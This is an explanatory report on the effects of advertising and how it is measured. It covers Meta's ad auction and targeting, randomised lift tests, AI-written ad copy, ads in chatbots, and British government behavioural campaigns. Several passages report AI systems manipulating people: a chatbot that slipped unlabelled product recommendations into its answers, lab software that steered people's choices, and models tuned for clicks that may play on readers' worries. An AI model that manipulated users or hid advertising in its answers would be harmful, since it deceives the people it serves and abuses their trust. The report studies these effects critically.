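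Their estimates also rely on small changes in advertising. Once they had accounted for place, season and the other factors, the median brand's advertising stock typically varied by only 3% of its average. The estimates are therefore good evidence about the effect of spending slightly more or less than usual, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a company stopped advertising for good or had never started.

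Effects too small to measure can add up if they last. As an invented example, suppose advertising adds 0.1 percentage points a year to a brand's market share by creating preferences that halve in strength every 20 years, losing about 3.4% a year. The gain would eventually level off at 0.1/0.034, or about 2.9 points, which is 29 times the effect of a single year. Nobody could reliably detect the yearly 0.1 points in ordinary sales data. Nobody has shown that television advertising works this way, but a five-year study of established brands could not rule it out. A platform that tested a new feature on its users for a month would have the same difficulty detecting small effects that accumulate.

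Shapiro and colleagues estimated the effect of each brand's advertising while holding rivals' advertising constant, so their estimates also don't measure the effect of all advertising together. The combined effect will be smaller than the separate estimates suggest if rival campaigns mostly take customers from each other, and larger if they bring new customers to the whole category. The estimated effects of the leading rival's advertising varied widely around zero, so neither pattern held generally.

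Galbraith made the even broader claim that advertising makes people want more goods overall, and he predicted that it would push them into debt. In 2010 Matthew Baker and Lisa George tested this prediction using the spread of American television in the 1950s, which reached some areas years before others. Households with earlier access became more likely to borrow to buy household goods. This fits Galbraith's prediction, but television also brought programmes full of comfortable homes, which could have had the same effect without any commercials.

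There is good evidence that extra television advertising for an established brand does little, but not much evidence about what a lifetime of advertising does. The small estimates are therefore not a good reason to dismiss worries about lifetime exposure, though they don't show that those worries are correct.

### Children and teenagers

Advertising may have a larger effect on children, who have fewer settled tastes and less experience of the products. In 2007 Thomas Robinson and colleagues gave 63 children, aged three to five, pairs of identical foods, one in McDonald's packaging and one in plain packaging, and asked which tasted better. For the chips, 77% preferred the McDonald's version and 13% the plain one. Even for carrots, 54% preferred the McDonald's version and 23% the plain one. The brand clearly affected what the children said about the taste, but the experiment could not separate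 the effect of advertising from that of happy visits to the restaurant.

Other experiments vary the advertising itself. In 2016, Emma Boyland and colleagues pooled studies in which people saw either food advertisements or something else, and then had a chance to eat. Children ate 0.56 standard deviations more after the food advertisements, while adults on average ate no more. But the advertisements may only have brought food to mind, so these studies provide little evidence about lasting tastes.

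Evidence over a longer period comes from Quebec, which has banned advertising aimed at children under 13 since 1980. Tirtha Dhar and Kathy Baylis compared French-speaking and English-speaking households there and in neighbouring Ontario. The ban had less effect on English-speaking families in Quebec, who could watch television from outside the province. Dhar and Baylis estimated in 2011 that the ban made the affected households 13% less likely to buy fast food in a given week. This is much larger than the effect of doubling a typical brand's advertising, but removing a whole category of advertising is also a much bigger change. The estimate is reliable only if, without the ban, the difference between the two language groups would have been the same in Quebec as in Ontario.

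In 2011, Chris Lovato and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of tobacco advertising that followed more than 29,000 young people who did not smoke at the start. In 18 of the studies, those who were more aware of tobacco advertising, or more receptive to it, were more likely to try smoking or take it up later. Teenagers who are already curious about smoking may notice cigarette advertisements more, so their curiosity probably explains some of the link. Researchers could not ethically test this by showing tobacco advertisements to a randomly chosen half of a school's students.

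Richard Pollay and colleagues used American data from 1979 to 1993 to study which brands smokers chose. They found that teenagers' choices were about three times as sensitive to advertising as adults'. Teenagers' choice of brand could respond this strongly even if advertising persuaded none of them to start smoking.

If advertising does persuade some teenagers to start smoking, nicotine can make them want cigarettes long after the advertising has stopped influencing them. An advertisement might only make a 14-year-old curious enough to accept a cigarette, without changing his tastes. If he then becomes addicted, he will go on wanting cigarettes long after he has forgotten the advertisement. A study that measured the advertisement's effect on sales over the following year would miss most of the cigarettes he goes on to buy.

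## How Meta's advertising system learns whom to influence

Each time there is space for an advertisement on Facebook or Instagram, Meta chooses one for the person who will see it, whereas a television advertisement reaches whoever is watching. It chooses by predicting what that person will do, and it learns to predict this from what people did after seeing earlier advertisements. Shops, charities and government departments buy advertising through this system.

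### From a goal to an advertisement

The advertiser first tells Meta what it wants people to do and how much that is worth. Meta's *Optimized Cost Per Mille Ads*, a guide for software developers updated in June 2026, gives the example of an advertiser that wants people to click a link. The advertiser values each click at $1.50, sets a daily budget of $10 and chooses anyone in the United States as the audience. It pays each time the advertisement appears, and Meta decides how much to bid for each appearance, bidding more when a click is likely.

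Advertisers can narrow the audience by age, location or interests. They can also upload a list of customers' email addresses and ask for a "lookalike audience" of similar people, as Instagram explains on its help pages. Meta then chooses which people in that audience see the ad.

The system needs data to do this. Meta records what people do on its own apps, and other companies send it records of what people do elsewhere, such as looking at a pair of shoes or buying them. Meta will optimise a campaign for app installations only if the app has reported an installation in the previous 28 days.

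*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) describes one way Meta condenses this data. Meta represents each user by an "embedding", a list of 72 numbers that captures things like which pages the person has liked and how many advertisements they have clicked. These numbers help Meta's models predict how the person will respond to an advertisement.

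The main prediction is the estimated action rate, the probability that this person will do what the advertiser wants. A separate quality score reflects feedback, such as how many people hide the advertisement, and falls if the advertisement contains sensational language or pleas for clicks.

An auction then decides which advertisement appears. In the early 2000s the search engine GoTo.com simply listed the highest bidder first, according to Zard. Meta uses a formula that Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give as:

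total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

Suppose three advertisements compete for a place on one woman's screen. The numbers here are invented.

| Advertisement | Bid per action | Estimated action rate | Bid × rate | Quality score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | $20 per purchase | 0.2% | 4.0¢ | 1.5¢ | 5.5¢ |
| Diet plan | $50 per subscription | 0.1% | 5.0¢ | 0.0¢ | 5.0¢ |
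| Mobile game | $2 per installation | 1.5% | 3.0¢ | 1.0¢ | 4.0¢ |

The woman sees the running shoe ad, although the diet company bid two and a half times as much. Facebook has told advertisers that "we subsidize relevant ads in auctions", according to documentation quoted in *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019). The result depends heavily on Meta's predictions. If its models predicted a 0.2% chance that she would subscribe to the diet plan, rather than 0.1%, the diet ad's total value would be 10 cents and she would see it instead.

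Advertisers don't see any of this. Imana and colleagues point out that Meta's models control all three terms of the formula, including the bid, because most advertisers set a budget and let Meta bid for them.

### How each result changes the next prediction

After the woman sees the shoes, Meta records whether she ignores them, hides them, clicks or buys. That record becomes training data.

Suppose Meta estimated purchase rates by counting. It has shown the shoe advertisement to 1,000 people like her and two bought a pair, which gives the estimated rate of 0.2%. It then shows the advertisement to another 1,000 similar people and four buy. The estimate rises to six in 2,000, or 0.3%, and the total value of the advertisement rises from 5.5 to 7.5 cents, so it wins more auctions for people like her. Meta's real models adjust a very large number of parameters instead of keeping a count, so a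 purchase by one person also changes the predictions for others who resemble her.

This process gives the system more data about the people it often shows the shoes to than about those it rarely shows them to. If its first estimate for somebody is too low, the system may never collect the evidence that would correct the estimate.

These predictions can divide an audience in ways the advertiser didn't ask for. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) reports on job advertisements placed on Facebook with identical targeting. Advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was about 90% male, while those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was about 85% female. Because the targeting was the same, the difference came from Facebook's delivery system.

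Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta now adjusts its bids on housing advertisements to reduce gaps in who sees them, and it has extended the adjustment to jobs and credit. If women receive half of all impressions that go to an advertisement's eligible audience, but 60% of the impressions for that advertisement, the gap is 10 percentage points. Meta must keep the gap between the sexes below 10 points for 91.7% of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 impressions. Imana and colleagues ran pairs of identical advertisements with and without the adjustment. The adjustment narrowed the gaps, but each advertisement reached fewer people for the same money.

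### Predicting a purchase and causing one

An advertiser wants sales that would not have happened otherwise. The estimated action rate measures something else, namely how likely a person is to buy after seeing the advertisement. In symbols, the first is

P(buy, if shown) − P(buy, if not shown)

and the second is only P(buy, if shown). The difference between the two probabilities is the advertisement's incremental effect.

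Suppose a shop can advertise to 1,000 regular customers or to 1,000 people who have never bought from it. Each campaign would cost $50, and the shop makes $10 on each sale.

| Audience | Would buy without the advertisement | Buy after seeing it | Sales recorded | Sales caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular customers | 10% | 10% | 100 | 0 |
| New people | 1% | 2% | 20 | 10 |

A system that correctly predicted a rate of 10% for the regulars and 2% for the new people would bid five times as much to reach the regulars. The shop's report would show 100 sales worth $1,000 for $50 of advertising, but the shop would have lost the $50. If it had advertised to the new people instead, it would have made $100 on the ten extra sales, a gain of $50 after advertising costs.

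More training would not correct this, because every purchase by a regular customer confirms the prediction. The system also cannot observe an advertisement's effect on any one person. It has to compare groups, as with the two pension defaults, usually by withholding the advertisement from some people at random. In *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, Lewis, Rao and Reiley describe how the industry's focus changed from "who to hit" to "what do I get".

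### When eBay stopped advertising

Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, describe a case much like the shop's at eBay, which paid search engines to place its advertisements above their ordinary results. In 2012 eBay stopped paying for advertisements on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine for searches that included the word "eBay", but kept them on Google for comparison. About 99.5% of the clicks it gave up came back through the free links to eBay on the same page, so almost all the people who clicked those advertisements would have gone to eBay without them.

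eBay switched off its Google advertisements in about 30% of American local areas for 60 days, but only for searches that did not name eBay. Sales hardly fell. Blake and colleagues estimated a return of −63%, or 37 cents recovered for each dollar spent, with a margin of error from −124% to −3%. An ordinary statistical comparison of spending and sales, adjusted for time and place, would have put the return at over 1,600%.

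The advertisements brought in new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on clicks by frequent customers, whose purchases did not change. Similarly, Ackerberg found that yoghurt advertisements worked mainly on people who had not tried the product.

eBay was unusually famous, so a less familiar company would probably lose more by going silent. Later experiments on Microsoft's search engine found that advertising on one's own name is more useful when competitors are also bidding for it. The gap between −63% and 1,600% is the more general lesson, because any advertiser that reaches people who are already about to buy can make the same mistake.

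### Whether better data can replace an experiment

Meta knows far more about its users than eBay's analysts knew about theirs, so it might be able to correct for the fact that some people would have bought anyway. Brett Gordon, Robert Moakler and Florian Zettelmeyer tested this in "Close Enough?" (2023). They took 663 randomised experiments at Facebook, ignored the people who had not been eligible to see the advertisements, and tried to recover the true effects by comparing eligible people who saw the advertisements with similar eligible people who did not. They had more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user.

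For outcomes such as purchases, the median increase in the randomised experiments was 5%. Without the control group, the better of two statistical methods estimated 24%, and the other estimated 64%. So even with Facebook's own data and modern machine learning, someone without a randomised control group would typically have overstated the effect about fivefold. An earlier comparison by Gordon and others, covering 15 experiments, reached a similar conclusion.

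The effect of one advertisement is hard to measure mainly because it is tiny compared with the other differences between people. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) gives the example of an advertisement that costs half a cent to show to somebody. If the seller makes $30 on a sale, the advertisement pays for itself by persuading one person in 6,000. Lewis and Rao calculate that if the people who see it are 10% more likely to buy anyway than those who don't, that difference will be 600 times as large as the effect of the advertisement. The figure of 600 requires a gap of ten *percentage points*, which is a lot. If the two groups would have bought at rates of 5.5% and 5% without the advertisement, the difference would be 30 times the effect, which is still more than enough to ruin the estimate.

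Randomised experiments remove that error but run into another problem. Lewis and Rao describe a typical campaign that costs 14 cents per person. To earn a 25% return it must add 17.5 cents of profit per person, or 35 cents of sales if half of each sale is profit. Over the two weeks, people spend $7 each on average, but most buy nothing and a few spend hundreds of dollars, so the standard deviation is $75. With N people in each group, the expected effect divided by its standard error is

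√(N/2) × 0.35/75

This comes to 3.3, a clear result, with a million people in each group, but only 1.04 with 100,000 in each. With the smaller groups, the experiment would fail to distinguish a profitable campaign from a useless one about three times in four. Telling a 15% return from a −5% return would normally take hundreds of millions of person-weeks of data.

*The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) reports that across 25 experiments, the median margin of error on the return was over 100 percentage points wide. An advertiser whose best estimate was a 25% profit might have lost 25% of its money or gained 75%. The companies were large retailers and brokers, and effects may be easier to detect for a small firm or a new product. Still, if experiments this large leave advertisers so uncertain, most companies cannot know whether their advertising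 pays, which helps explain how the television advertisers in the previous section could keep losing money.

### What Meta's own tests measure

One of the two kinds of experiment Meta offers advertisers is the "Lift" test, which divides users at random into a test group and a control group and runs the same auction for both. When the advertisement wins the auction for somebody in the control group, Meta removes it just before it appears and shows the runner-up instead. The difference in purchases between the two whole groups measures the advertisement's incremental effect. Burtch and colleagues checked 3,204 Lift tests from 2025 and found that the groups were about as similar as random assignment should make them. Only 0.16% of the differences in users' characteristics exceeded a fifth of a standard deviation.

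An A/B test on Meta compares two versions of a campaign, and Meta's system looks for the best audience for each. Across 181,890 of these tests, 22% of the differences between audiences exceeded a fifth of a standard deviation. If version A sells more than version B, it may be more persuasive, or Meta may have shown it to people who were more likely to buy. Burtch and colleagues, most of whom work for Meta, argue that advertisers need tests that include this targeting, because the same targeting will happen when the campaign runs for real. That is reasonable for choosing between versions, but because no group sees neither version, the advertiser can't learn from the test whether either one caused any sales.

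In 2025 Meta also began to offer "incremental attribution", which uses models informed by experiments to aim for purchases that would not have happened otherwise. This is clearly better for advertisers. It also makes the system more effective at influence, because it targets the people whose behaviour changes most rather than likely buyers, many of whom would have bought anyway. Some of the people it targets, like eBay's new customers, lack information. Others may be tired, lonely or impulsive, and the system counts their purchases equally.

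### Automated campaigns and advertisements in chatbots

Meta has been taking over more of the advertiser's work. In its Advantage+ campaigns, Meta chooses the audiences and placements and divides the budget. In October 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that spending through its fully automated tools had reached an annual rate of more than $60 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Meta wanted businesses to be able to supply just a product picture and a budget by the end of 2026 and leave the rest to Meta, including making the advertisement.

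Meta uses clicks to train software that writes advertisements. In 2025 Daniel Jiang and colleagues at Meta described AdLlama, a language model that rewrites advertisers' text. They used past campaigns to train another model to predict which wording would get more clicks, then trained AdLlama by giving it higher rewards for text with more predicted clicks. In a ten-week trial with almost 35,000 advertisers, AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7% compared with a model trained only to imitate good advertisements.

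The gain is modest, and the evidence for it is only moderately strong (p = 0.03). It was also a gain in clicks, so the trial does not show that AdLlama increased sales. But AdLlama is a working example of a system that learns the industry's techniques from records of what worked, without needing to be told why one sentence attracts more people than another. The trial did not examine whether the sentences informed readers or played on their worries.

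In December 2025 Meta began, in most countries, to use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose which posts and advertisements they see. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may then see advertisements for boots. Meta said it would exclude conversations about certain subjects, including health, religion, politics and sexual orientation. A conversation can reveal much that a click can't, such as why a person wants the boots, what she can afford and what she is unsure about. This could help a system predict what she prefers, or which argument would sway her.

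OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, with adult users in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. It places labelled advertisements below the answer and chooses them by the topic of the conversation and, depending on the user's settings, by past chats and how the user responded to earlier advertisements. OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers cannot read conversations, and that it will not place advertisements near sensitive subjects such as mental health. The same month, Anthropic promised to keep its rival assistant, Claude, free of advertising.

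Separating advertisements from answers matters because people are bad at spotting an advertisement inside an answer. Brian Tang and colleagues tested this in 2024 with a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its replies. Many participants did not notice the advertising, and they rated the unlabelled replies more highly than replies without it. When they learned about the advertising, they called it manipulative and intrusive. OpenAI says it keeps advertisements separate from answers, but outsiders cannot easily verify that advertising money has no effect on the answers.

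These markets are still small. WPP Media forecasts that advertising in generative search will bring in $5.1 billion in 2026, most of it in the United States. That is about 0.4% of all advertising revenue, a share it expects to exceed 9% by 2030. It also expects companies to advertise to software agents that shop for people. In its example, one agent detects that a product is running out, another researches a replacement, and the human only approves or rejects the order. An advertiser would then have to influence the agent's choice, and the customer might never see an advertisement.

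### Selling moments of vulnerability

In 2013 the media agency PHD surveyed American women about when they felt least attractive. Monday mornings came top, and PHD advised beauty companies to concentrate on such "prime vulnerability moments". This was a crude rule based on the average woman, whereas a platform with data on individuals might be able to find when each person is vulnerable.

Bruegel's *The dark side of artificial intelligence* summarises a 2021 model by the economist Daron Acemoglu. In the model, a platform detects when a user is likely to buy on impulse, then shows them advertisements for products that do them no good. The user is left worse off, the platform captures much of the gain, and companies make products that are not worth their cost.

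Suppose a gadget costs $25 to make and sells for $30. A man would get $20 worth of use from it, so he usually would not buy it. Late at night after a bad day, he briefly thinks it is worth $40. If an advertisement reaches him then, he buys the gadget and is $10 worse off by his usual standards. The seller makes $5 before paying for advertising, so together, he and the seller are $5 worse off than if he had not bought it. The seller would pay up to $5 for this sale, and a platform that can identify the moment can charge nearly that much.

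The model assumes that the platform knows the man's weak moments better than he does, and that he doesn't learn to avoid them. In a later model by Acemoglu and colleagues, users gradually find out that a product is poor. Platforms then harm users when a product's superficial appeal lasts a long time, but their data can benefit users when it wears off quickly. The outcome therefore depends on how fast people learn from disappointing purchases, which varies a great deal between products such as phone cases and diet plans.

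Meta's auction could produce the same result without anyone building a tool to detect vulnerability. In the earlier example, the diet plan lost to the running shoes by half a cent. If people who have just deleted several photographs of themselves subscribe to diet plans twice as often, the models can learn that pattern, and the diet plan will win at those times. But the estimated action rate can just as easily rise because a person has a real need. Someone whose boiler has just broken is also unusually likely to buy a boiler, and is glad to see the advertisement.

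In laboratory experiments, software has found and used weaknesses in how people decide. In 2020 Amir Dezfouli and colleagues had participants choose repeatedly between two boxes for a reward, while a program trained on such choices controlled which box would pay. The program had to reward each box equally often, yet it steered people to the box it was set to promote about 70% of the time. In a second task, a program arranged a series of symbols so that people made almost 25% more mistakes. These were artificial games with no advertiser's money at stake, so they show that such steering is possible but not that platforms do it.

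The evidence about real advertising is more disputed. In 2017 The Australian reported on a leaked document in which Facebook told an advertiser that it could tell when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook replied that it had never offered tools to target people by emotional state. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2025 that the company had let advertisers know when teenagers were feeling low, and that a girl who deleted a selfie might then see a beauty advertisement. Meta called her testimony false. The leaked document supports the claim that Facebook analysed teenagers' emotions and told an advertiser so, but it does not establish that Facebook showed any teenager an advertisement because of how they felt. Zard argues that online advertising systematically exploits such weaknesses, but his article is conceptual and does not measure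 how often this happens.

Internal Meta documents about fraud provide stronger evidence of a related harm. Reuters reported in November 2025 that, according to these documents, people who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them because the system treats the click as a sign of interest. Meta said the documents gave a selective picture of its work against fraud. They describe the ordinary feedback loop acting on people who are easily deceived, and the system does not need to detect a moment of weakness for this to happen.

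Meta could test for the broader problem directly by randomly withholding an advertisement from some people whose predicted response had suddenly jumped, and later asking those who bought whether they were glad they had. If the sales that the advertisement caused at such times led to many more refunds and regrets than other sales, that would strongly support the model of vulnerable moments.

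## British government campaigns on advertising platforms

Police forces, councils and government departments in Britain buy advertising from Meta and Google to persuade people to accept a vaccine, report a bad landlord or stay out of crime. None of these actions produces a sale that a platform can count, so public bodies find it harder than shops do to tell whether an advert worked.

*Influence government, platform power and the patchwork profile* (Collier, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) puts the UK government's annual marketing budget at nearly £1 billion, citing an October 2022 Guardian report that ministers had £930 million to spend on advertising space. Departments may have spent less than the budget allowed.

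The Government Communication Service, which trains and sets standards for civil servants who work in communications, treats behaviour change as a core part of their job. Its guidance, described in *Influence government* (Collier, Flynn and colleagues, 2021), divides a campaign into five steps, known as OASIS: set objectives, study the audience, choose a strategy, implement it, and score the results. Staff also learn to use the COM-B model to work out why people are not already doing what the government wants. They often score results by comparing them with an earlier baseline or a forecast, which gives weaker evidence than the Behavioural Insights Team's randomised trials.

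For the 2021 briefing, Collier and colleagues collected 154 public documents from central and local government, suppliers and individual campaigns. They warn that these documents may exaggerate the campaigns' effects. For the 2024 study, they used Meta's Ad Library, a database of adverts that Meta opened after political pressure over election advertising. Vetted researchers can see both the advert and the categories of people the advertiser chose to target.

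Between January and June 2023, Collier and colleagues found 15,325 adverts from 363 public bodies. The number of campaigns is much smaller, because one campaign can use hundreds of adverts, each for a different audience. The library was incomplete and covered only Meta, so the figures can't show how much of this advertising the government does or which bodies do most of it.

### The National Crime Agency's search adverts

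Websites known as booters charge customers $10 to $20 a month to launch denial-of-service attacks, which knock other people's computers or websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Many customers are young people who play video games, and many targets are probably other players. Buying an attack is illegal in Britain, but users commonly believe that it does little harm and is effectively legal.

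The National Crime Agency (NCA), which deals with serious and organised crime, bought Google search adverts from late December 2017 to June 2018 to challenge this belief. It aimed them at people aged 14 to 20 who were interested in gaming. When someone in Britain searched for a booter, they saw a warning that these services were illegal and that the NCA might take action against buyers. The advert linked to a page about the consequences of attacks and legal ways to use the same skills, such as a career in cyber security.

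The NCA developed the campaign with behavioural psychologists, using what its officers had learned from visiting young people at home. Some of the websites that sold the attacks, known as booters, earned money by hosting Google adverts, so the NCA's warnings appeared there too.

*Booting the Booters* (2019), a Cambridge study by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, evaluated the campaign. The researchers used a network of decoy computers that looked like servers booters could exploit. When booters tried to use them, the researchers recorded the attacks and identified the victims' countries. They compared Britain with the United States, where the NCA did not advertise. The table shows the slope of the trend in attacks, with each country's attacks set to 100 in June 2016.

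| Country of victim | Slope in 2017 | Slope during the NCA's adverts |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.2 | −0.1 |
| United States | 5.3 | 6.8 |

If the British slope had risen by as much as the American one, it would have reached 4.7. Instead, growth stopped and didn't resume until August 2018, about two months after the campaign ended.

Collier and colleagues think the adverts put off new users rather than changing the habits of existing ones. Under the four-way division, the adverts would have changed beliefs about the law and the harm done, but not anyone's taste for knocking an opponent offline. This could also explain why growth returned, since teenagers who became curious about booters in the autumn of 2018 had not seen the adverts.

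The researchers write that they are cautious about cause and effect, but also that the adverts led to "a clear and lasting reduction". Their evidence better supports the caution, because the adverts ran in only one country and other events there may also have reduced attacks. Just before the campaign began, a British court sentenced a 19-year-old in a well-known booter case, and attacks on British targets were about 20% below the expected level for the next three weeks. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) points out that the NCA was also visiting potential offenders at home and running workshops for them. A visit from an officer is probably more memorable than a search advert. In January 2018, the campaign's first full month, the adverts appeared about 12,700 times and received 517 clicks.

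Moneva and Leukfeldt tested whether the effect would appear elsewhere by studying seven similar campaigns in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden in 2021 and 2022. For each campaign, they used the same network of decoys to compare the change in attacks with the change in three or four European countries that had no adverts. Five of the seven campaigns had no statistically significant effect. Attacks fell by 36% in Portugal but rose by 30% during one of the two Dutch campaigns.

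These results weaken the case for the adverts but do not show that the adverts fail. The estimates are imprecise because attack numbers vary so much from week to week. The Finnish estimate is a 14% rise, but the data are also compatible with a fall of a quarter. The later campaigns also differed from the NCA's, since some of their adverts appealed to friendship among gamers rather than threatening punishment.

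An earlier Dutch test found that these social messages attracted the most clicks, but Moneva and Leukfeldt note that the most engaging adverts are not necessarily the best at changing behaviour. A police force that chose its wording by clicks would be measuring responses to the advert instead of its effect on behaviour, like the shop in the previous section.

The Cambridge result nevertheless influenced other work. In 2021 Collier and colleagues wrote that there was evidence the NCA's adverts had been "extremely effective" in dissuading people from particular kinds of online crime. By 2024 Collier and colleagues were writing that there was "little to no evidence" that the government adverts they had studied on Meta produced their intended effects.

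### Fire-safety messages for people who bought candles

A search for a booter shows fairly directly what someone is considering, but the Home Office reportedly used a less direct signal to target fire-safety adverts. According to Collier and colleagues, it obtained data on people who had recently bought candles and sent them the adverts through their smart speakers.

The evidence for this case is thin. It rests on a training podcast from the Government Communication Service, and the researchers' briefing mentions matches in one place and candles in another. The researchers do not report which company supplied the purchase data, how many people heard the adverts or whether any fires were prevented. An official announcement, *Government relaunches Fire Kills campaign*, names candles as a hazard and encourages people to fit smoke alarms, but does not mention smart speakers. Fire policy moved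 from the Home Office to the housing ministry in April 2025, according to the government's *Fire safety in the home*.

If the account is right, the campaign used shopping records as evidence of fire risk. That is a sensible inference, and a reminder to blow out candles is hardly sinister. It would mostly work by drawing attention to the danger, since people already know that candles can start fires. Someone who heard the advert might still object that a government department had used her candle purchase to decide what to play in her home. Franklin and colleagues' idea of preferences about how a change happens applies here, because she could welcome the advice but dislike how it was targeted.

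### Stand-ins for religion and ethnicity

Governments often want to reach groups that commercial advertisers have no reason to look for, or that Meta does not let them select. Meta offers no category for social housing tenants, for example, so when the housing department wanted tenants to complain about poor conditions, it targeted unemployed parents aged 18 to 44 with an interest in DIY. Collier and colleagues suggest that the department took an interest in DIY as a sign that a home needed repairs.

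Since early 2022 Meta has also prohibited targeting by sensitive characteristics such as religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation. Public bodies get round this by combining many permitted categories into what the researchers call a "patchwork profile". The researchers compared the profiles that different public bodies had built to reach Muslims.

Tower Hamlets Council in east London used one of the most detailed sets of targeting criteria to invite people to a meeting about hate crime. It selected people in the borough with interests such as the Islam Channel, hijab fashion and Ramadan recipes, and excluded those interested in drinking, online gambling or certain right-wing American commentators. It also selected people whose activity on Meta's apps rose during Ramadan, a category that Meta had created.

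Luton Council used a few religious terms, including "Quran reading", to target adverts that promoted Covid vaccination through interviews with cricketers. An NHS blood donation campaign combined categories for Islam with categories for African football, Bollywood and Romanian culture, apparently to reach several minorities with one advert.

These profiles infer who somebody is from what they click on, much as a recommender infers what they like. An advert aimed at Muslims may never reach a Muslim who rarely attends a mosque and follows only football pages, but may often reach a Christian who enjoys Ramadan recipes. Collier and colleagues say that the profiles make little allowance for Muslims who are not religiously observant. Missing an advert about a benefit or a vaccine matters more than missing one for shoes.

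Advertisers can also use location as a proxy for ethnicity. In March 2021 the intelligence services advertised jobs for one day, with pictures of mostly young Black people. The services selected students and graduates of certain universities. To get round the limits of Meta's categories, the government also used its own census to select postcodes in areas with large Black populations. In Manchester these postcodes covered Moss Side. According to census data reproduced in the research, about 47% of people in Moss Side West are Black, so more than half are not.

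The auction and Meta's predictions of who will respond determine who sees the advert, even when the advertiser has chosen a profile well. Collier and colleagues compare choosing categories to writing a prompt for an AI system, because the advertiser can't be sure what the result will be. A company may be happy if Meta finds it unexpected customers, but a public body may pay to reach people its message was never meant for.

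The Home Office ran a campaign to discourage refugees in France and Belgium from crossing the Channel in small boats. It targeted more than 600 audience segments in several languages with adverts that stressed the danger of drowning and the threat of detention. One segment combined interests such as the Syrian national football team with a category for people away from their families. Another selected all Arabic speakers who had recently been in Brussels, and it reached people as far away as Oman and Bangladesh.

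### The pandemic and the charge of covert fear

The most prominent dispute about British behavioural messaging concerned Covid adverts that almost everyone could see. It began with a paper by SPI-B, a group of behavioural scientists who advised the government during the pandemic. The group included Susan Michie, who had helped to develop the COM-B model of behaviour.

The paper is dated 22 March 2020, the day before the first national lockdown, and sets out options for getting people to keep their distance. SPI-B wrote that many people did not yet feel personally threatened, and that the "perceived level of personal threat" needed to rise among those who were complacent, "using hard-hitting emotional messaging". It added that such messages would work only if they also told people how to reduce the threat. The paper's other options included clearer guidance, appeals to protect others and support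 for people who had to isolate.

Some of the government's adverts were frightening. In a 2020 poster, it told people that if they went out they could spread the virus and "people will die". In January 2021 it showed hospital patients in oxygen masks and asked viewers whether they could look the patients in the eyes and say they were helping by staying at home.

Critics argued that the government had used fear to control people without telling them. In early 2021 Gary Sidley, a retired clinical psychologist, and colleagues complained to the British Psychological Society about "covert" psychological strategies. Laura Dodsworth's book *A State of Fear* (2021) made a similar case and quoted Gavin Morgan, a psychologist on SPI-B, as saying that using fear as a means of control was not ethical. Simon Ruda, a co-founder of the Behavioural Insights Team, wrote in 2022 that the level of fear the government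 had conveyed was its most serious mistake in the pandemic.

Several SPI-B members, including Michie and the psychologist Stephen Reicher, replied in the *BMJ* in January 2022. They said the government's attempts to frighten people had gone against its scientific advice, which had emphasised support and practical information. The government had defended the hospital adverts by citing the pressure on the NHS and the lives that staying at home would save.

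The scientists are right that critics often leave out the paper's sentence about telling people what they can do. But the paper did propose using emotional messages to raise the sense of threat, so the idea of using fear was not entirely the government's own. This doesn't prove that the paper led to the adverts, since ministers and advertising agencies could have decided to frighten people without advice from psychologists.

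WhatsApp messages that The Daily Telegraph published in 2023 are better evidence of what ministers and officials intended. In December 2020 Matt Hancock, the health secretary, proposed to "frighten the pants off everyone" with news of a new variant. The following month Simon Case, the head of the civil service, called the "fear" or guilt factor vital. These remarks are informal, but they are strong evidence that the fear was at least partly deliberate.

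Whether the advertising was wrong depends partly on whether it made people's beliefs more accurate. In the earlier formula, a frightening advert can raise P(s), a person's estimate of how likely the virus is to kill them or someone they meet. Broad advertising reaches both people who underestimate the danger, whose beliefs would become more accurate, and people who already overestimate it, whose beliefs would become less so. In July 2020 the consultancy Kekst CNC found that Britons on average thought Covid had killed about 7% of the population, roughly 100 times the real share. The adverts weren't the only cause of this error, since people are bad at estimating small percentages and the news was also frightening.

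Their effect on behaviour is just as uncertain. Lockdown became law within days of the SPI-B paper, and the adverts ran in every part of the country. We therefore cannot tell from records of people staying at home how much was due to fear rather than the law, closed shops or concern for others.

### Who can see a targeted message

The pandemic adverts provoked an argument because journalists, psychologists and members of parliament could see them. Fewer people see a targeted advert, and those who do may not know why it reached them. Collier and colleagues give the example of a Home Office campaign against knife crime, with messages printed on chicken shop boxes. Critics called the boxes racist but paid little attention to the campaign's targeted online adverts.

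The researchers describe several harms that outsiders might therefore miss. Adverts about knives could make teenagers think that more people carry them and lead some to carry one for protection, similar to the boomerang effect in the Californian energy experiment. Police records can also create a loop if officers use them to decide which young people to watch and advertise to. The extra attention produces more records about the same group, which then seem to justify the targeting. Collier and colleagues present these as risks and do not measure how often they occur.

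They also recognise that fraudsters, extremists and sellers of illegal services advertise on the same platforms, and that these messages may go unanswered if public bodies stay away. This is the strongest argument for the NCA's adverts, because booter services were buying Google adverts to find customers.

In New Lines Magazine's *The UK Uses Targeted Facebook Ads to Deter Migrants*, a member of the research team asks whether the government has a right to influence people in this way without their knowledge, and whether any protections exist. Protection currently depends partly on the platforms. Meta has removed many government adverts, including some from the Home Office's refugee campaign, often because the advertiser had not declared them as political or issue adverts. Google ended Norway's campaign against cybercrime early for an alleged breach of its rules. These decisions limit what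 governments can do, but they enforce company policies that voters have no say in.

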